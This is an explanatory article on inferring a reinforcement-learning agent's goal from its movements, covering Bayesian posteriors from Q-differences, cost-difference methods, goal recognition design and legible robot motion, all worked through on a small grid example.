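# Inferring a reinforcement-learning agent's goal from its movements

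## What does it mean to infer an agent's intention from its movement?

Goal recognition is the task of working out what an agent is trying to reach from what an observer can see it do. The agent can be a person, a robot or a program in a simulated world. The program may have learned its behaviour by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical score. The observer can be a person or another program. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) lists plan recognition and intention recognition as common names for the same task.

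For example, an agent might start at (0,0) on a grid and head for either goal A at (6,3), six squares east and three north, or goal B at (6,-3). It can step north, south, east or west, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The agent steps east to (1,0), and an observer must infer which goal it is heading for. This step doesn't help the observer decide, because it reduces the distance to both goals from nine steps to eight. A step north would have been evidence for A, because it would have left the agent eight steps from A and ten from B.

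### The vocabulary, on the grid

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, which on this grid is just the agent's square. An action is one of the four steps. A reward is the number the agent receives after an action. Here it is -1 for every step until the agent reaches its goal, and nothing after that. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used almost the same rewards for the figures in their maze animations, except that those figures could also move diagonally, for a reward of -√2, and received -1 for standing still, the same as for a step. States, actions, rewards and a rule for how each action changes the state together make up a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

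A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning produces a policy by letting the agent act, scoring what happens, and shifting the policy towards the actions that led to more reward. After enough rounds, the policy is usually good at earning reward in the situations it was trained on, though nobody has written a goal into it.

The value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards. For an agent going to A by a shortest route, the value of (0,0) is -9. The Q-function gives the same kind of total for a state and a first action: take this step now, then carry on. (Strictly, both depend on how the agent behaves afterwards; the numbers here assume that it carries on as well as possible.) Stepping south from the start costs 1 and leaves A ten steps away, so its Q-value for A is -11. The four possible first steps come out like this:

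| First step from (0,0) | Q-value if the goal is A | Q-value if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| East | -9 | -9 |
| North | -9 | -11 |
| South | -11 | -9 |
| West | -11 | -11 |

An action's Q-difference is the gap between its Q-value and the best one available. A step north has a Q-difference of 0 for goal A and 2 for goal B, so it helps an observer tell which goal the agent has. A step east has a Q-difference of 0 for both goals. A step west has a Q-difference of 2 for both, so it is a mistake under either goal, but it doesn't help the observer tell them apart any more than a step east does.

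Many formulations also shrink later rewards by a discount factor below 1. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) used a factor of 0.9, with 100 points for reaching the goal and nothing for anything else. Because steps carried no penalty, the discount made a short route better than a long one. The grid penalizes each step, so it doesn't need a discount for this.

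A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A prefix is its opening part, which is often all the observer has while an answer is still useful. The candidate goals are those the observer chooses between, here A and B. The prior is the probability the observer gives each candidate before seeing any movement, and the posterior is the probability after seeing it. If the prior is one half each and the observer has no reason to think the agent prefers one route to another, a step east leaves the posterior at one half each. A step north raises the posterior for A above one half, by an amount that depends on how reliably the observer assumes the agent picks good steps.

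The observer computes a Q-function for each candidate goal without using anything from inside the agent, either by planning or by training stand-in agents, and then checks which Q-function best fits the observed steps. If the real agent navigates differently from the stand-ins, the Q-values describe the stand-ins rather than the agent.

### Three things that go by the name of intention

An agent's intention can mean its destination on a particular run, what it was rewarded for in training, or its learned goal, which is whatever the trained policy pursues in a new situation. Suppose an agent was rewarded in training for parking on a charging pad that always stood at A, in the north-east, and it now travels to A. Its destination was A, and its training reward was for being on the pad. Its learned goal might be either the pad or the north-east spot, since the run to A fits both. An observer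 could distinguish these two goals only if somebody moved the pad, say to B.

People mix these meanings in everyday talk. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) reports 264 separate statements that people made while watching reinforcement-learning agents learn, 23 of them about the agent's goals. One was "It is trying to avoid the ice". That could mean that the route on screen goes round the ice, that the training penalised ice, or that this agent would avoid ice anywhere. The person who said it may not have meant any one of these in particular.

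Most recognition methods estimate the destination, which is the easiest of the three to check because an observer can wait and see where the agent stops. But an agent may change its destination or make stops on the way. Baker and colleagues begin with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may just be moving erratically, or she may have changed her mind or finished an errand that nobody noticed. They built separate models for goals that change midway and for goals with stops along the route, and compared how well each matched people's judgements.

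Outsiders need a further argument to infer the training reward from the destination, whereas the developers wrote the reward and can look it up. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call the obstacle degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. On the grid, a shortest walk to A is optimal if each step has a reward of −1, if each step has a reward of −5, or if only arrival is rewarded, with a discount. It is also optimal if every reward is zero, because then all walks are equally good. Ng and Russell choose among the candidates with a heuristic, preferring the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule is sensible, but it is an assumption the observer adds to the evidence from the movements.

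Inferring the learned goal requires a different kind of argument, one about situations the observer has not seen. *CoinRun* (2023) distinguishes the "intended objective", the reward the trainers used, from the "behavioral objective", the reward the policy acts as if it were maximising both in training and in new environments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents whose two objectives differ, such as one that still avoids obstacles competently but navigates to the wrong place.

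Observing an agent in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another, even for a well-informed observer. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an observer who has data on the outcomes of every decision, including the quantity the system tries to maximise. The observer may also assume that the system chooses optimally and has correct beliefs about what its decisions do in the training environment. In one example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and must then treat patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that agree on every observation from training, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second. On a utility scale from 0 to 1, the training data are consistent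 with either treatment being the worse one, by up to 0.4 in one direction and 0.8 in the other.

The paper still leaves room for prediction. It also derives an exact condition under which an observer can rule out some decision for certain. Loosely, this condition is easier to meet when the new circumstances were already common in training. A run to A is presumably decent evidence about further runs on much the same grid. It is weaker evidence about a grid where somebody has moved the pad, which is when the learned goal matters.

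### Goal recognition, inverse reinforcement learning, imitation

Goal recognition takes a single trajectory, often only a prefix, and a list of candidate goals. It returns either one goal from the list or a posterior over all of them. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) follows the usual definition, which assumes that exactly one goal on the list is correct and that the recogniser is not given the answer.

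Inverse reinforcement learning takes many demonstrations and returns a reward function that would explain them. In principle this can be any reward function, not just one from a list of candidate goals. Imitation learning also takes demonstrations, but it returns a policy that behaves like the demonstrator and does not identify the reason for the behaviour. In *GRAIL*, Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) make these distinctions and add that inverse reinforcement learning typically needs full trajectories and a known model of how actions change the state. Three steps of one run would not give an observer either of these.

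On the grid, a goal recogniser given the steps east, east, north and the candidate goals A and B returns a posterior that favours A. An inverse reinforcement learning method given a few hundred complete walks returns a reward for every square. The rewards might be high at A or low everywhere south of the middle row, since either would explain the walks. An imitation learner trained on the same walks can walk to A.

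Inferring an agent's reward has uses beyond copying its behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two motives from Ng and Russell's work: to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function from which to build an agent that does well in the same domain. A reward is also often a much shorter description than a policy. For example, "-1 per step until (6,3)" fits on one line, whereas a policy needs an entry for every square.

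However, an algorithm can copy an expert well without knowing the expert's reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives an algorithm whose policy performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is useful for anyone who wants a competent apprentice, but a successful copy is poor evidence that an observer has found the reward the expert was pursuing.

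The three address different questions, but a method built for one can be used for another. For goal recognition, Elhadad and colleagues use imitation learning to train one policy per candidate goal, then score the observed prefix against each policy.

### Where the methods came from, and who wants the estimates

In the 1980s, early plan-recognition researchers such as Kautz and Allen encoded the plans an agent might follow in a library, and a program matched the observed actions against it. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) replaced the library with a list of possible goals and a planner, a program that searches for an efficient sequence of actions leading to a goal. The method kept a goal if some optimal plan for it contained the observed actions in the right order. In the paper's floor-plan example, two observed moves between rooms rule out one of three possible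 destinations. The test failed when an agent strayed from every optimal route. A year later, Ramírez and Geffner's *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* gave an example of such a walk on an 11-by-11 grid, where the earlier method would have ruled out all six possible goals, and replaced the yes-or-no test with a posterior. Cognitive scientists had meanwhile developed a similar method to explain human judgement. Baker and colleagues proposed that people use "inverse planning": they assume that others plan more or less rationally, and work backwards from actions to goals. Participants watched figures move through mazes and judged the goal during the movement, judged it in retrospect, or predicted what the figure would do next. The results supported the model, though the displays were deliberately simple. Since 2022, recognisers have increasingly used learned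 policies instead of a planner. Amado and colleagues trained one table of Q-values per candidate goal. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaced the tables with neural networks, which allowed it to handle continuous movement. *General Dynamic Goal Recognition using Goal-Conditioned and Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses changing sets of goals with a policy that takes the goal as an input. In 2026, Elhadad and colleagues trained on demonstrations instead of rewards, so that the recogniser could learn how agents behave when they do not act optimally.

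Estimates of an agent's goal are useful both to people who work beside robots and to the robots. Amado and colleagues describe a service robot that should fetch the right utensils for someone cooking, without interrupting to ask. The robot needs to infer the goal before the cook picks up the utensils, which is why so much of this work concerns prefixes, the early parts of a sequence of movements.

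People who monitor autonomous systems often have little except movement to go on. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) consider agents that can communicate only poorly or not at all. They estimate the agent's state, not its goal, and they add a term to the training reward for actions that make this estimation easier. In an aircraft-tracking problem, they found a policy that made the state easier to estimate and did its main task almost as well as before. This method requires control of the agent's training. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 test problems included intrusion detection, with fifteen candidate goals, where defenders could not use the method because they don't control how an intruder is trained.

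Adversaries may also want to infer an agent's goal, which gives the agent a reason to make its goal hard to infer. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with planning one path for several observers at once. Some are "negative" observers, against whom the agent can head towards a decoy or keep its route ambiguous.

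## How does an observer turn a trajectory into probabilities over goals?

The standard calculation starts from Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a candidate goal G and observed movements O:

P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O)

P(G) is the prior and P(G | O) is the posterior. The likelihood, P(O | G), is the probability that an agent with goal G would have moved as this one did. P(O) is the same for every goal, so the observer can leave it out, multiply each goal's prior by its likelihood, and rescale the results to sum to 1.

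The likelihood is the hard part, because it needs a model of how an agent would move if its goal were A and how it would move if its goal were B. In *WoRD*, Anschel and Keren (2026) use a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a plausible route in small steps. Their program generates routes for each candidate goal, steers them towards the observed movements, and reweights the goals by Bayes' rule. Most work in this field uses a simpler model, which needs only the Q-values from the previous section.

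### From Q-differences to a posterior

The simpler model assumes that an agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones. The observer works through four steps for each candidate goal G:

1. Find the Q-difference of every observed step and add them up. Call the total D(G).
2. Multiply D(G) by the rationality parameter β, and take the exponential of minus the result.
3. Multiply by the prior P(G).
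4. Divide by the sum of these weights over all the candidate goals.

In one line, with H running over the candidates:

P(G | O) = P(G) exp(−β D(G)) / Σ P(H) exp(−β D(H))

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) give almost this formula in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, a paper about agents that try to defeat such an observer. They leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1. They also subtract in the opposite order, so a bad step counts as a negative number and the minus sign disappears. They print the prior as a factor outside the fraction. With two equally likely goals, the results would then add up to one half, so the version here has the prior inside the sum.

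The formula is easier to follow as odds. The odds of A against B are the prior odds multiplied by exp(β(D(B) − D(A))), so the two totals affect the odds only through their difference. A step west adds 2 to both totals and leaves the odds unchanged.

On the two-goal grid, take β = 1 and equal priors. A first step east has a Q-difference of 0 for both goals, so both weights are 1 and the posterior for A stays at 0.5. A first step north has a Q-difference of 0 for A and 2 for B, so the weights are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, and the posterior for A is 1/1.135, or 0.88. After a second step north, D(B) is 4 and the posterior is 0.98. After a third, the posterior is 0.998 and the agent is level with A. A fourth step north would be an equal mistake under both goals, so the posterior would stay at 0.998.

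### How much of the answer is β

A different β turns the same steps into very different probabilities for A:

| Steps north from the start | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| Two | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |
| Three | 0.65 | 0.998 | above 0.99999 |

An observer who assumes β = 3 is as sure of the agent's goal after one step as an observer who assumes β = 1 is after three. They saw the same movement and agree about the map, the goals and the priors, so the difference comes only from how careful each assumes the agent is.

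*Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, uses the common model of how an agent chooses each step, a Boltzmann or softmax policy. The probability of an action is the exponential of β times its Q-value, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all available actions. (The paper uses a parameter λ, which is 1/β.) The agent picks at random when β is 0 and gets closer to always taking a best action as β grows. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

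At the start of the grid, two of the four steps are good for A and two are mistakes. An agent bound for A would make a mistake on this first step about 45% of the time if β is 0.1, 12% if β is 1, and 0.25% if β is 3. These percentages are also the posteriors for B after one step north. The posterior of 0.88 for A at β = 1 therefore comes entirely from the observer's assumption that 88% of such steps are good. It might be a fair estimate if somebody has measured how often agents of this kind make mistakes. If β = 1 is only a default, the observer can still rank A above B but has little reason to trust the number.

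A β from one setting does not carry over to another, either, because β multiplies a quantity measured in units of reward. If each step on the grid had a reward of −5 instead of −1, every Q-difference would be five times as large, and β = 1 would give the same probabilities as β = 5 gives now. Under the discounted reward scheme of Amado and colleagues, for instance, the first step north has a Q-difference of about 8.2 for B, and an observer with β = 1 would assign A a probability of 0.9997.

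### The ancestor: cost differences

Liu and colleagues base their sum of Q-differences on the work of Ramírez and Geffner, whose 2010 method uses no Q-values. For each goal, a planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. The cost difference Δ is the first cost minus the second. Ramírez and Geffner then assume that

P(O | G) / P(not O | G) = exp(−βΔ)

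The two probabilities on the left add up to 1, so P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). A smaller cost difference gives a higher likelihood.

Suppose the agent on the grid has stepped north once. If the goal is A, the lowest-cost routes with and without that step both have cost 9, so Δ is 0 and the likelihood is 0.5. If the goal is B, the costs are 11 and 9, so Δ is 2 and the likelihood with β = 1 is 0.12. The posterior for A is then 0.81, compared with 0.88 from the sum of Q-differences. It rises to 0.97 after two steps north and 0.995 after three. The two methods use different formulas but agree about which goal is likelier and by roughly how much.

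The methods' results differ more visibly when one goal leaves the agent less choice. Add a third candidate goal C at (6,0), due east of the start, with equal priors of one third, and let the agent step east. That step is optimal for all three goals, so the sum of Q-differences leaves each of them at 0.33. But an agent bound for C has no other good first step, whereas an agent bound for A or B could equally well have gone north or south. The shortest route to C takes 6 steps if it includes the step east and 8 if it doesn't, so Δ is −2. The 2010 method gives C a posterior of 0.47. The full softmax policy gives 0.45, because it divides by a sum over all the available actions, and that sum is smaller when only one of them is good. The four-step recipe omits this division, so it loses some of the evidence.

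Ramírez and Geffner defend their version with an example like this one, but they acknowledge that it also relies on an approximation, which lets the single optimal plan of each kind stand for all the plans of that kind. On the grid there are 84 shortest routes from the start to A, and 28 of them begin with a step north. If the agent chose evenly among the 84, it would step north first a third of the time, but the method gives a likelihood of one half. The approximation works best when the optimal plan is unique and every other plan is much less likely, which is far from the case on an open grid with dozens of equally short routes.

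The older method needs only two planner calls per goal, rather than a Q-value for every state, action and goal, and it can handle gaps in the observations. But it needs a good planner. Ramírez and Geffner tested whether the program could guess which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks after seeing half of the agent's actions. With an optimal planner, it took 1,423 seconds per problem on average and always had the right word among its top candidates. With a fast, greedy planner, it took 53 seconds, but the right word was among the top candidates only 54% of the time.

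In *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017), Masters and Sardina made the calculation faster. They still started with the cost of the best route that includes the observed steps, but subtracted the cost of the best route overall instead of the best route that avoids those steps. They proved that this changes the cost difference only when every optimal route to a goal passes through the observations, as with the step east towards C. This never happened in their randomly generated problems, so they built an example by hand. The original formula gave the goal straight ahead a probability of 0.342 and the other two 0.329 each, while the simpler one gave all three 0.333. On maps of connected rooms, with the first half of each path observed, the original formula took an average of 32 seconds per problem and the simpler one took 2.4.

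The simpler cost difference can also be computed from Q-values when moves have certain outcomes and there is no discount. In that case, a step's Q-difference is the extra cost that the step commits the agent to. The sum of these extra costs over the observed steps is the cost of the best route that includes those steps, minus the cost of the best route overall. For B after one step north, both calculations give 11 − 9 = 2.

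### Why only the current square matters

The sum of Q-differences has a term for every step the agent has taken, but almost all of it cancels if moves are deterministic (a step north always leads north), there is no discount, and each step carries the same penalty whichever goal the agent has.

Call the squares the agent has visited s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T, the current square, and call the cost of a step c. Write V_G(s) for the value of square s when the goal is G. The Q-value of the step from s_t to s_{t+1} is −c + V_G(s_{t+1}), since the agent pays c and then continues from the new square. The best Q-value available at s_t is V_G(s_t) itself. The step's Q-difference is therefore

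V_G(s_t) + c − V_G(s_{t+1})

When the observer adds up these differences, the value of each intermediate square appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. What remains is

D(G) = V_G(s₀) − V_G(s_T) + cT

The last term is the total cost of the walk so far. It is the same for every goal, so it has no effect on the posterior. The weight of a goal is then its prior multiplied by

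exp(β(V_G(current square) − V_G(start)))

One step north raises the value for A from −9 to −8 and lowers the value for B from −9 to −10. The gap is 2, and the posterior for A is 0.88 as before. An agent that goes east twice and north once reaches (2,1). So does an agent that goes east twice, south three times until it is level with B, and then north four times. The posterior for A is 0.88 in both cases, although an observer might wonder about the second agent's detour.

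On this grid, for any square in a row y between −3 and 3, the value for A exceeds the value for B by 2y, so the posterior for A is 1 / (1 + exp(−2βy)) and does not depend on the column. With β = 1, it is 0.5 along the middle row and 0.88 along the row above. Beyond A's row the posterior stops rising, because the gap in value can never exceed 6, the distance between the two goals. With β = 0.1 this ceiling is 0.65, so the posterior for A is only 0.65 even when the agent is standing on A. An observer would have to treat the agent's stopping there as separate evidence.

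Masters and Sardina found the same cancellation using costs and described this kind of goal recognition as "inherently Markovian", meaning that the current state holds everything relevant. The extended version, *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019), begins with a traveller who wanders an airport terminal, buying a paper and a coffee on the way to a boarding gate. If the security staff know which entrance the traveller used, one sighting gives them the same ranking of the gates as a record of the whole walk would. They can also compute the ranking for every spot in the terminal before anyone arrives.

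Masters and Sardina's result covers the ranking but not the exact probabilities, because they keep Ramírez and Geffner's form, 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). A cost common to all goals would cancel in a plain exponential when the observer divides by the sum, but it doesn't cancel in this form. For an agent seen at (0,1), the single-sighting cost differences are −1 for A and 1 for B, which gives A a posterior of 0.73 instead of 0.81. Masters and Sardina noticed such discrepancies in their 2017 experiments and reduced them by adding a large constant to every cost difference. This makes their formula behave like a plain exponential, and on the grid it changes A's posterior to 0.88.

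The 2019 paper also derives a radius around each goal within which that goal is certain to be the most probable. For two goals, the observer adds the distance between them to the distance from the start to the goal in question, subtracts the distance from the start to the other goal, and halves the result. For A this is (6 + 9 − 9)/2 = 3. Every square fewer than three steps from A lies above the middle row, where A is the likelier goal, and (6,0), exactly three steps away, is a tie. A can also be the likelier goal outside this radius, as it is at (0,1), eight steps away.

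The same formula appears in research on deception. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer who can close off parts of a map or make them harder to cross, and who wants to do this where it will hurt the agent most. The observer's belief in a goal is the prior multiplied by exp(V_G(current state) − V_G(start)), rescaled so that the beliefs over all goals add up to 1. This lets the agent work out in advance what the observer would believe at each point on the map, and then search for a misleading route without keeping track of every possible history.

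The values in that formula differ slightly from the ones on the grid because Suttle and colleagues use a softmax value function, which replaces the best Q-value at each state with a smoothed maximum over all the actions. A parameter α sets the amount of smoothing and represents how inefficient the observer expects the agent to be. With α = 1, deterministic moves and no discount, the logarithm of a step's softmax probability is exactly its Q-value minus the value of the state, so the full softmax likelihood also telescopes and recovers the evidence lost in the example with goal C. Their setting allows discounting and moves with random outcomes, and they present the formula as an approximation.

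Subtracting the value of the start keeps the observer from favouring a goal just because it is close to the start. If only the remaining distance counted and the candidates included a spot at (2,0), two steps from the start, an observer with β = 1 would think this spot about 1,100 times as likely as A before the agent had moved. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) applies a similar correction to whole demonstrations. Its posterior depends on the reward collected along the path minus the logarithm of a partition function, which is a total over all the paths the agent could have taken. A path counts in favour of a goal when it collects more reward than those possible paths usually do for that goal. The partition function is hard to compute, so the method trains a network to estimate the posterior instead.

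Each of the three conditions for the cancellation can fail. The agent can reach (1,1) by going north then east, or east then north. Under the discounted rewards of Amado and colleagues, the Q-differences for B add up to 8.2 on the first route and 9.1 on the second, so the route matters again. The third condition fails if, for example, crossing certain squares carries a larger penalty for an agent bound for A than for one bound for B, because the total penalty for the walk so far then depends on the goal.

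Chance breaks the cancellation in a different way. Suppose the ground is slippery, and a step east occasionally carries the agent one square north or south instead, equally often. If the agent chooses east but slips north, its choice still favours neither goal, so the sum of Q-differences leaves the posterior at 0.5. An observer who looks only at the agent's position would give A a probability of about 0.88 because of the slip. The full calculation is correct without modelling the slips in the likelihood because, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, the probabilities of what happens after an action are the same under every hypothesis about the reward, so they cancel from the posterior. But the observer must see which action the agent chose, and a camera that records only positions may not show this.

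### What the calculation takes for granted

The observer needs a complete list of goals. Dividing by the sum makes the posteriors of the listed goals add up to 1, even if the agent is going somewhere else. Liu and colleagues argue that in strategic settings an observer usually has some idea of an opponent's likely goals. This seems reasonable for an airport with numbered gates, but less so for a trained agent whose goal nobody chose from a list.

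This also assumes the agent keeps one goal for the whole run. D(G) sums over every step so far, so if the agent switched goals halfway, the early steps would still count towards the goal it had dropped.

The parameter β sets how close to optimal the observer assumes the agent's behaviour is. A finite β allows mistakes, but large mistakes are rarer than small ones, and each is independent of the last. An agent that always prefers one of two equally short routes makes no mistakes in this sense, but its habit can still mislead the observer. Elhadad and colleagues call the assumption of near-optimality restrictive for this reason, among others.

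Finally, the observer must know the values that the agent's own choices reflect, which requires the right map and the right costs for every candidate goal. Masters and Sardina treat β partly as a way to allow for doubt about this, with a lower β suiting an observer who is unsure that the agent weighs costs in the same way. Lowering β makes the observer less confident about every goal at once, so it cannot correct a cost that is wrong for only one of them. If a fence that the observer doesn't know about blocks the direct way south, an agent bound for B may have to start by going north, and the observer will count that step as evidence for A at any β above zero.

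## Why do the first movements often say so little?

Even an observer who has the right map, the right costs and the right β may learn nothing from an agent's first steps. A step is evidence only if the candidate goals give it different probabilities. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of A against B by

P(step | A) / P(step | B)

If an agent is equally likely to take a step whichever of two goals it has, the ratio of the two likelihoods is 1 and the odds between the goals do not change. More computing power or a sharper camera does not help. The problem is worst at the beginning of a run, because all the routes start from the same square and many of them overlap for a while.

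### The same nine steps in a different order

Every shortest walk to A on the two-goal grid takes nine steps, six east and three north, in some order. If the agent takes all its east steps first, the posterior for A stays at 0.5 for six steps and then, with β = 1, rises to 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. If it takes all its north steps first, the posterior reaches 0.88 after one step. Averaged over the nine steps, the posterior for A is 0.65 on the first walk and 0.98 on the second.

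Suppose the agent is equally likely to take any of the 84 shortest walks to A. If its first k steps are all east, the three steps north must fit into the remaining 9 − k. The chance that it has given no evidence of its goal after k steps is therefore the number of ways to place those three steps, divided by 84. For one step, this is 56/84, or 2/3.

| Steps taken | Chance that the agent has shown nothing | Best possible accuracy |
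|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 88% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 99% |

The last column assumes that agents bound for B choose in the same way, and that the observer knows this. An observer who has seen a step north or south then knows the goal, and one who hasn't has an even chance of guessing it. No recogniser can beat these figures on this grid. This limit matters when reading published results, because researchers usually report accuracy at a given observability, the share of the trajectory that the observer has seen. Elhadad and colleagues go as low as 10%. Two steps out of nine is an observability of 22%, and the best possible accuracy at that point is 79%, so a low early score may be due to the map rather than the method.

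The figures also depend on how the agent chooses between equally good steps. If it chooses at random at every square, with equal odds, instead of picking a whole route, the chance that it has shown nothing about its goal is one half after one step, one quarter after two and one eighth after three. If training has left it with a habit of going east first, it shows nothing for six steps on every run. All of these agents have the same reward, so an observer can't tell from the reward which kind it is watching.

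A stretch shared by the best routes to several goals can still be informative, though. As the previous section showed, a step east favours the third candidate, C at (6,0), under the full softmax policy. With β = 1 and equal priors, each step east multiplies the odds of C against A by about 1.6. After six steps, the posterior for C is 0.90, and A and B are still equally likely.

### The longest stretch that gives nothing away

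Someone who controls the agent's environment can shorten this ambiguous stretch. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) asked how far an agent can travel before its goal becomes clear, and how to change the environment to reveal the goal sooner. They call a path non-distinctive if it is the beginning of an optimal path to at least two different goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of a map is the length of its longest non-distinctive path. On the two-goal grid it is 6, the length of the walk along the middle row to (6,0).

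One example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, one for domestic flights and one for international. A passenger can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, which reveals their gate, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier that blocks one move cuts it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate.

A wall on (3,0) has a similar effect on the grid. The agent can still go east twice, but it must then turn north or south, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls from 6 to 2. Of the 84 shortest walks to A, 64 avoid the wall, and no agent has to walk further. For agents that choose evenly among the available walks, the average number of steps that reveal nothing about the goal falls from 1.5 to 0.8. A wall on (1,0) would cut the worst case to 0, but it would leave only 28 of the 84 walks.

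Keren and colleagues allow a change only if it doesn't lengthen the shortest route to any goal. If C were also a candidate, either wall would lengthen the shortest route to C from six steps to eight, so the rule would forbid both. An observer could instead put a total of twelve screens along both sides of the middle row beyond the start, so that anyone going to A or B would have to leave the row at once.

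To compute the measure without listing every route, Keren and colleagues plan for two imaginary agents that start together, one heading for each goal. Each step the agents take together counts as slightly less than the same step taken separately. If this reduction is small enough, leaving a shortest route never lowers the total, so the best joint plan keeps the agents together for as long as shortest routes allow. The number of steps before they part is the worst-case distinctiveness. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result. On a set of grid-navigation problems, this method took 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 20.3 seconds for a search that extended the shared routes one step at a time.

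Finding a useful barrier was harder. With 30 minutes per problem, the better of their two search methods found a way to reduce the worst case without making anyone's route longer in 21% of the grid-navigation problems, 47% of those in a second grid domain, 14% of the logistics problems and 9% of those about spelling words with blocks. When it succeeded in the first three domains, it cut the worst case by between three and four steps on average. In one problem, forbidding a single move cut the worst case from 4 steps to 0.

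The measure assumes that agents act optimally, that moves have certain outcomes and that the observer sees everything. If agents act optimally, one step north proves that the goal is A. An observer with β = 1 allows for mistakes, so it gives A a probability of only 0.88 after that step. Mistakes can also keep both goals possible for longer. If an agent may take routes up to two steps longer than the shortest, it can take eight steps on the grid before its moves reveal its goal, for instance by going to (6,0) and then taking one step back and one forward. Keren et al., in *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, extended the measure to agents that stray from the best routes on purpose or naively.

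The figure of 6 is also a worst case. An agent that picks evenly among the 84 walks to A takes the worst one only once in 84 runs on average, so 6 is a poor estimate of how long an ordinary agent will stay ambiguous. It is a better estimate for an agent that is deliberately hiding its goal, since that agent would look for this walk.

### Legible and predictable movement

Robot designers, by contrast, often want a machine's movement to reveal its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable movement from legible movement. Movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and correctly.

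The legibility of the first part of a path is simply the posterior for the true goal. In the notation of a recent review by Li (2026), *The Legibility Methods in Agent Systems*, where S is the start, Q is the current position and G* is the true goal,

L(S→Q) = P(G* | S→Q)

This again needs a likelihood. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, give Dragan and colleagues' version as

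P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C(S→Q) − C*(Q→G)) / exp(−C*(S→G))

Here C is the cost of the movement so far and C* is the lowest possible cost between two points. This is Masters and Sardina's cost difference, negated and exponentiated, so on the grid it gives the same posteriors as the sum of Q-differences with β = 1.

On the grid, the agent can be legible without taking a longer route, because going north first is as short as going east first. Legibility can conflict with predictability when there is only one shortest route. If the agent can move in any direction, with a penalty of 1 per unit of distance, the shortest route to A is a straight line of length 6.71, which is also the route that an observer who knew the goal would expect. After one unit along this line, the posterior for A is 0.61. If the agent sets off due north instead, the posterior is 0.71 after one unit, but the whole journey is at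 least 7.32 units, or 9% longer. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues supported the prediction that legibility and predictability can conflict in this way.

An agent can also exaggerate its movements too much. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, wrote an algorithm that makes a robot's goal clearer by bending its path away from the expected one, up to a limit on how surprising the path may be. In their studies with novice users, legibility rose significantly within this limit. Beyond it, the users found the movement confusing and became much less confident that they knew the robot's goal. The likelihood formula doesn't predict this confusion, because a detour that is equally unlikely under every candidate goal cancels out of the posterior, as a step west does on the grid. A person who sees such a detour can start to wonder whether the robot is heading for any of the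 candidates.

### Agents trained to move legibly

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent on the grid gets the same reward whether or not it goes north first. Several groups have changed the reward, or the finished policy, to make the agent favor going north first.

Faria and colleagues use a method called a policy legible Markov decision process, which they introduced in earlier work. They first compute a Q-function for each candidate goal. They then train the agent on a new reward, which is the probability of its true goal given only the current state and action. With equal priors, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, write this reward as

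exp(β Q_true(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_m(s, a))

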